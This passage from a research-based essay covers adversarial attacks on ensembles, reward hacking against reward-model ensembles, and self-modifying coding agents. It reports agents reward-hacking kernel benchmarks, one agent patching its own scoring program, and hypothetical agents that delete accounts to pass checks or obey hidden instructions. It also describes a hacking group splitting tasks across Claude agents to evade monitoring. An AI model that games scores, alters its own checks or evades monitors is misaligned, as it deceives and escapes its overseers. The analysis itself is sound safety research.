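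One combination, called feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the three outputs differ too much. Its designers chose the two simplifications to complement each other, since one removes small changes to many pixels and the other removes large changes to a few. They reported that it told altered pictures from ordinary ones 99.74 per cent of the time against static attackers. The adaptive attack evaded it on every test picture. On handwritten digits, the attacker had to change the picture 23 per cent more to beat the combination than to beat the colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, the combination took less change to beat. A picture that beats the combination will usually beat each part as well, so the attack on the colour reduction had probably not found the smallest change that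 works. The published distances are therefore upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

The second combination had 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, one trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists trained on subsets. Its designers assumed that no attacker could fool all the relevant classifiers at once. Warren He and colleagues added up the errors of all those classifiers and searched for a picture that made the total favour a wrong digit chosen in advance. They succeeded with every picture, and all the relevant classifiers agreed on the wrong digit. They had to change the pictures 81 per cent more than for a single classifier, but the change was still small.

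This result weakens the case for stopping whenever members disagree. Disagreement was a useful warning when programs or models made mistakes on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can search for inputs that make every member give the same wrong answer.

For the third combination, He and colleagues took three detectors that separate groups had designed and rejected any picture that at least one of them flagged. The average change needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 to 0.18 on their scale. They attributed the small gain to transfer between detectors, but transfer was very uneven. Pictures designed to evade one detector also evaded a second 96 per cent of the time, while pictures designed to evade the second evaded the first only 21 per cent of the time. The lower rate did not protect the combination because low transfer helps mainly against an attacker who knows only some of the detectors,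 and this attacker searched for pictures that evaded all three together.

Adding models to an ensemble does not necessarily make it harder to find inputs that fool it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied a defence with up to 72 models, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. When the transformations were reversible, such as rotations, pictures designed to fool just one model cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 33 per cent on average. When the transformations lost detail, as compression does, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent under a similar attack. The number of models made little difference, so the loss of detail seems to have provided most of the protection.

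### A defence that confused its attackers

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that uses an ensemble made from parts of one network. The network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Separate classifiers score the possible categories using the network's internal layers. A rule called CrossMax adjusts these scores so that no layer or category can dominate. It then ranks each category by its third-highest score across the layers instead of its average, so an attacker gains little by fooling one or two layers.

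The defence did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. It correctly labelled 62 per cent of the attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 48 per cent of those from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that the attacks had failed largely because the noise and CrossMax made the scores fluctuate, so the directions the attacks calculated seldom led to nearby adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. As a check, the team retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example close to it. The original attack code found one in only 60 per cent of cases.

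The team then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which made the directions more useful, and searched for adversarial examples against that version. Many of these examples also fooled the original defence. Averaging the calculations over many draws of the random noise and searching for longer improved the attack further.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
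| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Simple search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the noise as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Longer search and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence is the same in every row, and only the search improves. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the real figure, provided the attack follows the rules.

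The first version of this evaluation reported that their accuracy fell almost to zero, but the attack contained a programming error. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and the program measured each round's change from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160 instead of 8. Fort (2025) describes how he found the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The evaluators acknowledged it and published the corrected figures above.

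Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence and reported a preliminary accuracy above 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. That does not conflict much with the corrected evaluation's result of 14 per cent, which came from only 100 pictures and is compatible with a true accuracy of about 8 to 22 per cent.

His other objection is that some successful attacks change what people see. In a lecture by Fort, most of the audience labelled an altered picture of a house as a road, just as the model had. When people see the same thing as the model, its answer is arguably not a mistake. But Fort showed the audience only two pictures and a short list of categories, so the lecture cannot establish how common such cases are. Zhang and colleagues found that some changes resembled the wrong category and others did not.

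### Defences that withstand a designed attack

Some ensembles come with a proof that they can withstand some attacks designed for them. In randomised smoothing, one of the established methods that Zhang and colleagues list, a model classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Two almost identical pictures produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so if the vote is one-sided enough, no small change to the picture can reverse it. The guarantee is probabilistic, because the 1,000 copies are only a sample, but it covers every attack below a calculated size, including attacks not yet invented. It doesn't cover larger changes, and the method needs 1,000 runs per picture.

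*CEAR* (2026) applies guarantees of this kind to an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, and reports larger guaranteed limits than earlier ensembles. Combining the networks' outputs with a form of median worked better than using fixed weights when the networks were confident and the changes were small, but worse when the changes were larger.

Training against the search can also help, though without a guarantee. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the researchers defeated a recent ensemble defence and called the design of robust ensembles "pretty much unsolved". They then proposed treating training as a game in which an adversary picks the altered pictures that the ensemble handles worst, and the ensemble gains new members that handle them better. They report that their method beat both earlier ensembles and large single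 models.

More recent defences have made gains against particular attacks, sometimes with large losses elsewhere. *AdROD* (2026) concerns object detection by self-driving cars, where an attacker might place a specially designed patch in the scene. Giving each ensemble member a differently transformed image cut the attack's success rate by 26.3 percentage points on average, compared with varying only the members' internal weights. It also lowered detection accuracy on ordinary images by 10.5 points, though another part of the system is designed to recover some of that loss.

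SAFER, a defence described in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), kept about 73 per cent accuracy on one image dataset under two attacks designed on a substitute model. But the paper limits its claims to attacks of that kind and describes attacks designed against SAFER itself as an open challenge.

Strengthening each member of an ensemble can make the members more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how strongly each network reacts to small input changes makes it harder to fool, but also makes adversarial examples transfer more often between networks. The LOTOS training method reduced that transfer and improved the ensemble's resistance to attackers who cannot see inside the networks.

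Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose measuring shared weaknesses by the number of different altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. Each input may fool different models. If the attacker wants to fool 17 of 20 models, the measure is 0.05 when one altered picture fools all 17, and 0.85 when each of them requires a separate picture.

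On handwritten digits, pools of networks with different architectures scored higher than pools whose members differed only in their starting weights or training details. The researchers then trained 20 varied networks further on 240,000 pictures labelled by a single "teacher" network. After this training, the attacker needed fewer pictures. Each network was still about as hard to fool as before, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the change.

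The measure was designed for separate products, but it is also relevant to voting, because a majority vote fails whenever one picture makes more than half of the members give the same wrong answer. The measured scores are upper limits, because a better search might find pictures that fool more models at once.

### A model that exploits its own judge

Many language models learn from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to estimate how much people would like an answer. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model slightly overrates answers with bullet points, the language model will tend to produce more and more bullet points. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical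 review, explains that the reward model must be accurate on the kinds of answer that training steers the language model towards, as well as on existing comparisons.

The search can take two forms. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model in many small steps towards higher scores. Each step builds on the earlier ones, as it does for the attacker who changes one feature at a time.

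Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of one layer and the order of the data. They used a larger reward model to make the comparisons and treated its scores as the true quality. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

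The experiment compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance between the scores. Suppose one reward model wrongly gives a bad answer 9 and the other four give it 2, while all five give a decent answer 3. The bad answer wins on the average, by 3.4 to 3. It loses on the lowest score, by 2 to 3, and loses by more under the third rule if the penalty is half the variance. But if all five models give the bad answer 9, it wins under every rule.

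With best-of-*n* and up to 12,500 answers per question, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the comparisons were wrong, but the two more cautious rules did not. All three rules improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean comparisons and 75 per cent when a quarter were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

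The test favoured ensembles in one respect. Another reward model defined quality, so any preference that model had for long answers counted as good judgement rather than an error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, with different random starting values and different samples of the same text, then turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models built from different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

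This design let the team compare five-member ensembles built from a single original model, as in Coste's experiment, with ensembles whose members each came from a different original model. On a summarising task, a larger reward model judged that answers chosen by the more varied ensemble beat the unimproved model's answers 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for the less varied ensemble and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. The more varied ensemble generally did better in reinforcement learning too, but the two differed little when the team trained models only for factual accuracy.

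Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the combining rules. Taking the average score was usually best or nearly best, and taking the lowest was generally worse. They also found more overoptimisation when a separate language model judged the results than when the larger reward model did. This supports the doubt about using a reward model to define quality.

The more varied ensemble still had errors that all its members shared. About 8 per cent of the answers in the training comparisons were lists, and people did not prefer them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original, and the longest series of characters found in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, also doubled. When the team rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers,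 perhaps because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Taking the lowest score offers little protection against these errors, because every member gave these answers high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training produces answers so unlike the original comparisons that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the model against every scoring rule that correlates well enough with the true reward, including rules nobody has built, rather than against a small ensemble. This covers more possible errors than five reward models can, but the developer has to decide how strong the correlation must be.

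### When averaging judges helps

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much protection averaging gives when a program picks the highest-scoring of *K* answers. Suppose there are *J* judges, which may be reward models or language models. Each judge's errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors on the same answer is ρ. By the same formula as for averaged forecasts, the error of the average score has variance

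*v* = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*)

The main condition for averaging to help is that ρ is below 1, so that the judges do not all overrate the same answers. Extra judges shrink only the second term, so *v* never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive.

Search enters through a second formula. If large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

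√(2*v* × ln *K*)

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question and so doesn't affect which one wins. In the experiments with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The table shows the limit in multiples of σ, the typical error of one judge.

| Judges | Best of 32 answers | Best of 12,500 answers |
|---|---|---|
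| 1 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 4, with independent errors | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4, with a correlation of 0.56 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 100, with independent errors | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 100, with a correlation of 0.56 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

With correlated errors, going from four judges to 100 lowers the limit only slightly, and a longer search more than cancels the gain.

The limit grows slowly with *K* because of the bell-curve assumption, which fails if some rare type of answer earns an enormous undeserved score from every judge. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet that assumption at each step. They say this condition can fail in full reinforcement learning, where Eisenstein's team saw the lists become more common.

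Disagreement between judges is a poor guide to the remaining risk of error. With four judges, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 cuts their expected disagreement by nine-tenths but makes the variance of the average's error 3.7 times as large. The judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge gives a report of a finished database migration 8 out of 10, the report may deserve an 8, or every judge may have overrated it by 3. The owner needs an outside check, such as a person comparing a sample of the migrated accounts with the originals.

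Another language model is a doubtful substitute for that check. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where answers that one judge scored higher tended to get slightly lower scores from the other.

In the main experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and several combinations of five judges chose among them. At least one answer was right on about 37 per cent of the problems. Selecting by the five judges' average score gave a right answer on 10 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the single judge that had done best on other problems. The lowest-score rule gave a right answer on one more problem than the average did. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the five judges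 together did slightly better than the single judges did on average.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a limit that does not assume a bell curve. To get a useful figure from it, they would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers whose quality had been independently checked, but they had 80.

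## Experiments on selecting among variants

In selection, a developer tests many variants of an agent and keeps the best. The variants can differ in their model, in the random numbers used to train it, or in the instructions and program around it. Selection works only if the variants differ in the quality the developer wants and the test reveals that difference. Both conditions held for the radar programs written by coding agents, where a million tests against a reference program separated the failure-free programs from the rest.

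### The arithmetic of passing a test

Suppose 10 per cent of variants are sound and always pass a test, but 5 per cent of the unsound ones pass too. Out of 1,000 variants, 100 sound ones and 45 unsound ones pass, so 69 per cent of the variants that pass are sound. If only 1 per cent of variants are sound, 10 sound ones and about 50 unsound ones pass, so 17 per cent of those that pass are sound. Producing more variants doesn't change these percentages, because both groups grow in proportion.

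A second test that also lets through 5 per cent of unsound variants, independently of the first, raises the 17 per cent to 80. But tests, like ensemble members, can have common-cause failures. If both tests miss the same flaws, the same unsound variants pass both and the figure stays at 17 per cent.

Selection does not improve reliability if the variants are all equally reliable. Suppose 100 variants each fail once in 1,000 trials on average. About 37 will complete 1,000 trials without failing, by luck, and they will fail as often in future as the 63 that the developer discards.

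Longer tests reduce the role of luck, but they need to be very long when failures are rare. A developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials. An agent that failed exactly that often would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 30,000. This calculation is for a single agent chosen in advance. If a developer tests 100 agents that all fail once in 10,000 trials, about five will pass, and the developer may pick one of them. To reduce the chance of even one agent passing to 5 per cent, the developer would need about 76,000 trials per agent, or 7.6 million in all.

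The content of the trials matters as much as their number. Suppose the owner of the database job tests each agent on a copy of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts from the old data. An agent that mishandles customers with two surnames will look perfect if the sample contains no such customer, which happens 37 per cent of the time. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an address line will pass unless someone puts such an instruction in the test data. If the owner ranks agents by how few accounts fail the final check, the agent that deletes faulty accounts to avoid failing it may come first, ahead of an honest agent that leaves them in place.

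### Models that differ only in a random seed

The simplest variants are copies of one model trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier this way for *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

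A copy's score on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its score on pixelated ones. Scores on different kinds of damaged picture, such as blurred and pixelated, were also only weakly related. D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that many different models do equally well on the standard test and training arbitrarily produces one of them.

The researchers found similar differences in medical models. Ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the models estimated the chance of disease about equally well with the four familiar camera types but differed clearly with the fifth. Ten models for skin conditions also seemed to differ in how well they performed on one skin type, though the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

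Selection can help with underspecification, because some of the copies perform better than others under the new conditions, but it can't help when every copy has the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so a developer could train 1,000 copies for the highest accuracy on that data and all of them would learn to use the marks.

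Even where the copies differ, choosing among seeds may improve scores less than changing the model. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, the best of 50 copies would score about 25 per cent. A larger classifier, trained on far more pictures, averaged 55.5 per cent.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether random seeds that produce high accuracy on one set of images also do so on another. He trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The networks averaged 94.4 per cent accuracy, and the best exceeded 95 per cent. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that the networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. He estimated that the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03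 points, compared with 0.15 points for their accuracy on the test set, so nearly all the apparent differences between them were due to chance.

The networks did differ in which pictures they got wrong. This doesn't help selection when they all make about the same number of mistakes, but it can help an ensemble. In a version of the experiment without the usual random changes to the training pictures, single networks averaged 87.5 per cent accuracy, while a large ensemble of them reached 91.2 per cent.

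Jordan found two exceptions that reconcile his result with D'Amour's. The first is unstable training. When he adapted BERT, a large language model, to a new task 1,000 times, the runs differed in true accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2 points, so it was worth picking a good one. The second is test data that differ from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on similar photographs but 0.26 on sketches. A developer who needs a classifier for sketches can therefore gain something by testing several copies on sketches, but will learn almost nothing about which to choose by testing them on photographs.

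### Archives of agents that rewrite themselves

More recent experiments select among whole agents. They usually keep the model fixed and vary the harness around it, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory and the program that controls each step. Since the harness is largely code, an agent that can program can also rewrite its own harness.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its own program only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are seldom practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead. A coding agent writes a modified version of itself, which the system tests on programming tasks and stores in an archive. The test scores influence which stored agent the system modifies next. The archive lets the system return to an agent that is not the current best but might lead to a better one.

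*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Salesforce, describes two problems with simpler searches. If a system only ever modifies its latest agent, early changes restrict all later ones. A change that helps with one kind of task can also make the agent worse at another. DarwinX therefore compares each new agent with its parent on each task, and accepts it only if the gains exceed the losses and the losses stay below a set limit.

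For example, suppose a change raises success on accounts with two surnames from 20 to 90 per cent but lowers success on foreign addresses from 100 to 70 per cent. If the limit on losses is 10 points, DarwinX rejects the change despite the net gain of 40 points. It can also merge agents that are good at different tasks, and keeps the merged agent only if it solves everything its parents solved.

DarwinX tests an accepted agent again before using it as a parent, because one good result may be luck. An agent that solves a task half the time has a one in eight chance of solving it three times in a row. Without the second test, the system might build many later agents from one that had not actually improved.

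Two DarwinX experiments tested whether the gains carry over to other tasks. In the first, DarwinX developed an agent on 94 tasks and then gave it one attempt at each of 41 others. It solved 68.3 per cent of them, 7.3 points more than the original agent, a difference of three tasks. In the second, DarwinX developed an agent on artificial web tasks, and success on real ones rose from 43.5 to 93 per cent. The second result is much stronger evidence that improvements from selection can generalise.

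Not all such systems generalise so well. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can mistake adaptation to a test for general progress if they use the same tasks to modify agents, select them and report the results. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared how agents performed on the tasks used to select them and on other tasks. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. Both systems selected agents using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark.

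Ren's group also tested its own method, ELITE, which does not use task results. In each round, ELITE writes seven modified agents, has a language model read their code, and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. Simple programs check that each agent runs and has the necessary parts, but not how well it solves problems. All three methods started with the same agent and DeepSeek model. The table shows the percentage-point change in their success rates.

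| Method | The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +26.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | +28.3 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ELITE | +25.6 | +9.3 | +5.3 |

ELITE, in the third row, gained about 26 points on the 60 tasks without ever using their results, so those tasks must leave more room for improvement than the other two benchmarks do. The first row's gain on them may therefore not be almost entirely adaptation to the test, though it looks that way. The last two columns are better evidence of the drawback of selecting by score, because ELITE gained five to nine points there and the selected agents gained almost nothing.

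The pattern was weaker with a Qwen model, where the two selecting systems gained between 0 and 8 points on the other benchmarks and ELITE gained 9 and 11. Each DeepSeek result averages only three runs, and the selecting systems had just one run each with Qwen. The comparison also comes from ELITE's designers, although some of them had worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine too.

In a further test, Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep whichever of the seven agents solved the most tasks, instead of combining them. Success on the 60 tasks rose from 85.6 to 91.7 per cent, but fell by about three points on SWE-bench Verified and seven on Polyglot. This was a single run, but it fits the main result. Removing the simple checks did far more damage, leaving the final agents worse than the original on all three benchmarks. A simple test that catches broken programs can therefore be very valuable, even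 though it doesn't measure how good a working program is.

### A selected line with less reward hacking

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, reports a case where selecting agents by score made them exploit the score less, though one might expect the reverse. In Weco's system, AIDE², one agent does AI research tasks, such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm, and a second agent proposes changes to the first one's code. The modified agent sees one score while it works, but the system judges its solutions on hidden data and keeps the change only if the hidden score improves.

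In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected changes that could be scored had raised the visible score, so a system relying on that score instead of the hidden test might have accepted them. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

The company then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task it had not used in selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips, and were shown how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2 per cent faster by itself but lost over half of that gain in the training program or crashed there.

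The original agent engaged in reward hacking in 55 per cent of 38 cases (about 21). The rate fell to 39 per cent (about 15) for the agent AIDE² had reached by step 47, and to 32 per cent (about 12) for the final agent, from step 85. Weco's human-designed agent scored 39 per cent (about 15). The final agent did better than the human-designed one by about three cases, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing, but a difference that large would still arise roughly one time in 20 between two agents equally prone to reward hacking, if the cases were independent.

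The measure is also flawed, because an agent that never made a kernel faster would score zero, and a kernel can fail to help in a real program even if the agent didn't try to exploit the test. The reported rates all come from the first of the company's three selection runs, so the result covers only a single line of agents.

Srikanth and colleagues do not know which changes lowered the rate. One possible cause is an instruction added during the run, telling the model that it will be scored on hidden data and should prefer solutions that generalise. The team says the system never explicitly optimised for the fall. That is true of kernels, but AIDE² did select against a related fault, since an agent that overfitted to the visible score would tend to do worse on the hidden one. The result is therefore better evidence that hidden tests help than that selection alone makes agents honest.

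Luck may also have affected the selection. The seven accepted changes raised the hidden score by 0.075 in total, an average of about 0.011 each, and the team treats differences of up to 0.007 as noise. The team acknowledges that a change accepted by mistake becomes the basis for all later ones. The final agent's results on the outside benchmarks suggest that most of the overall gain was real, but not that each of the seven changes helped.

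### Exploits and costly safety features

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer wanted it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes self-modifying agents especially dangerous. An exploit that earns a high score can spread to every later agent. The search can also alter or remove safety features inside the agent, such as permission checks.

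Selecting variants by test score could remove a useful safety feature. Suppose an agent spends 5 per cent of its budget checking deletions, and the check prevents a disaster on one task in 10,000. In a test of 100 tasks, there is a 99 per cent chance that the check prevents no disasters. A variant without the check has more budget for the tasks and will probably score at least as well. DarwinX's limit on losses might not preserve the check, because it covers only losses on the tasks in the test.

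The evidence for this argument is uneven. Lin and colleagues planted 40 harmful changes in Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed to modify itself. All 40 persisted, and the framework's security scanner did little to stop them. This is good evidence that a self-modifying agent can retain an attack long after the attacker has gone. The experiment does not show that selection favors harmful changes or removes safety features, because the researchers planted the changes themselves.

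AIDE² is a closer example of selection rejecting an expensive precaution. Its search proposed three versions of a majority vote to be taken before the agent submitted its answer, and the system rejected all three. The best scored 0.031 below the agent it was meant to replace. According to the agent's own analyses, the extra model calls used up money that could have paid for more search under the fixed budget. Rejecting the vote may have been right for research tasks, where a failed attempt does little harm, but it could be dangerous for an agent that deletes accounts.

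Another accepted change shows how hard it can be to tell an improvement from an exploit. One task had a scoring program that crashed on every test case if any single case failed. The final agent contained a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the search repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. Still, the patch changed how the agent's own work was scored, and selection would also have favoured a dishonest patch that raised the score. Keeping the scoring program where the agent cannot alter it would prevent that.

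Experiments with reward models have measured how selection exploits an imperfect judge, but the claim that selection removes safety features rests mainly on reasoning about the burden those features impose.

### Safe trials and the conditions that matter

Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve an agent if its failures during testing do no harm and the tests match its real use. Byrnes, whose main worry is distribution shift, thinks tests of advanced AI will not match its real use. He imagines millions of AIs that think much faster than people, learn continually, coordinate with one another and could reshape the world if they chose, and no safe trial could reproduce those conditions.

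The usual reply is that AI will improve gradually. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and correct its faults while they are minor, before building the next one. On this view, the gap between testing and use never becomes very large.

Byrnes answers that small steps do not remove the gap between a safe trial and the first situation in which an AI could do irreversible harm. He compares the gradual approach to testing whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by exploding one at a tenth of the planned power, then one at two-tenths, and so on. Passing one test does not make the next one safe, and the first failure would ignite the atmosphere. His former colleagues built a sensor that also had to work the first time its spacecraft flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere, but they understood it well enough to rely on earlier tests with heat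 and radiation.

Byrnes says his argument does not depend on how fast AI improves, though a faster pace would leave less time for each round of tests. Weco tested whether its selected agents could speed up the process by having one of them propose the changes. After three runs, the average hidden score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent proposed them. The company calls the result inconclusive.

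The argument for gradual improvement is strong when faults appear early in a mild form and people can undo the damage. Reward hacking on kernels is one such fault, since researchers could measure it in a harmless setting and compare successive agents. The owner of the database job could also start by moving 100 accounts, inspecting them and restoring the old data if anything was wrong.

Selection among variants is much less effective when a fault appears only if the agent has an opportunity that the trials didn't give it. For example, an agent that would misuse access to a company's bank account will not show this fault in trials where it has no such access.

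Even a small risk of irreversible harm at each step adds up over many steps, just as it does over many copies of an agent.

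## Safeguards around the agent and the incidents of 2026

A vote or a test makes a harmful decision less likely, while a safeguard outside the agent can limit the damage if one is made. In the database job, the owner could give the agent read-only access to the old database. All four agents that err once in 1,000 steps would then leave the original accounts intact, even the one that obeys hidden instructions and the one that deletes accounts to pass the final check. Read-only access blocks changes regardless of why an agent attempts them. The new database might still contain errors, but the owner could run the job again.

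Suppose an agent maintains 100,000 customer accounts, and each month there is a one in 1,000 chance that it tries to delete them all. The expected loss is 100 accounts a month. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects every member of an ensemble, a vote cuts the expected loss to about ten accounts a month, but a shared failure still deletes all 100,000. If the owner instead adds a rule that blocks the agent after 50 deletions until a person approves more, and the rule always works, the worst case falls to 50 accounts and the expected loss to 0.05 accounts a month. If the rule fails one time in 100, the expected loss is about one account a month, nearly all of it from the cases when the rule fails.

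Limits on an agent's permissions also block some useful actions, as rules that require agreement do. They cannot make an agent competent either. For example, restricting its permissions won't help it work out whether "Ana García López" has one surname or two.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, whose text can be identical to that of an ordinary business email. The harm is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

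Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the information a model lacks is available. An email scanner can examine the links in a message. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about a user's purpose than any single request. They accept a few exceptions where the model itself should refuse, such as requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context.

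A hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits their argument. Anderson (2026) explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group known as GTG-1002 split an espionage operation into tasks that looked harmless individually and gave them to separate Claude agents. A vote among several copies of Claude would hardly have helped, because every copy would have seen the same harmless-looking task. Anthropic's monitoring also failed when the group divided the work, so a safeguard outside the model needs the wider context too.

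Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either kind are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that training a model to behave well is useless, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, prompt injection and reward hacking, which are the main worries for the owner of the database job. If a developer could train a model not to pass a check by deleting accounts, agents built on it would be safer in almost any company. That supports O'Keefe, but the owner would still want permissions that block deletion in case the training failed.

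### Checks that share the agent's mistakes

Many safeguards outside an agent are themselves language models that filter its inputs or review its actions. Ghanem applies the reasoning of Eckhardt and Lee, and of Littlewood and Miller, to an agent and its checker. If the inputs that mislead the agent also tend to mislead the checker, more mistakes get past both than if the two failed independently. An owner can test for this by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from another source. Suppose the agent errs on one step in 1,000 and the checker misses 5 per cent of errors planted by a tester. The owner might then expect one undetected error in 20,000 steps. But if the checker misses 40 per cent of the agent's own errors, the true figure is one in 2,500, eight times as many. The planted errors have to be realistic, because if they are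 too easy to spot, the checker will look worse on the agent's own mistakes by comparison.

Buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, as the comparisons of many companies' models showed. Ghanem cites another analysis, of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own. Ghanem's broader claim, that models which write, defend and attack software will fail together, is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured all three roles at once.

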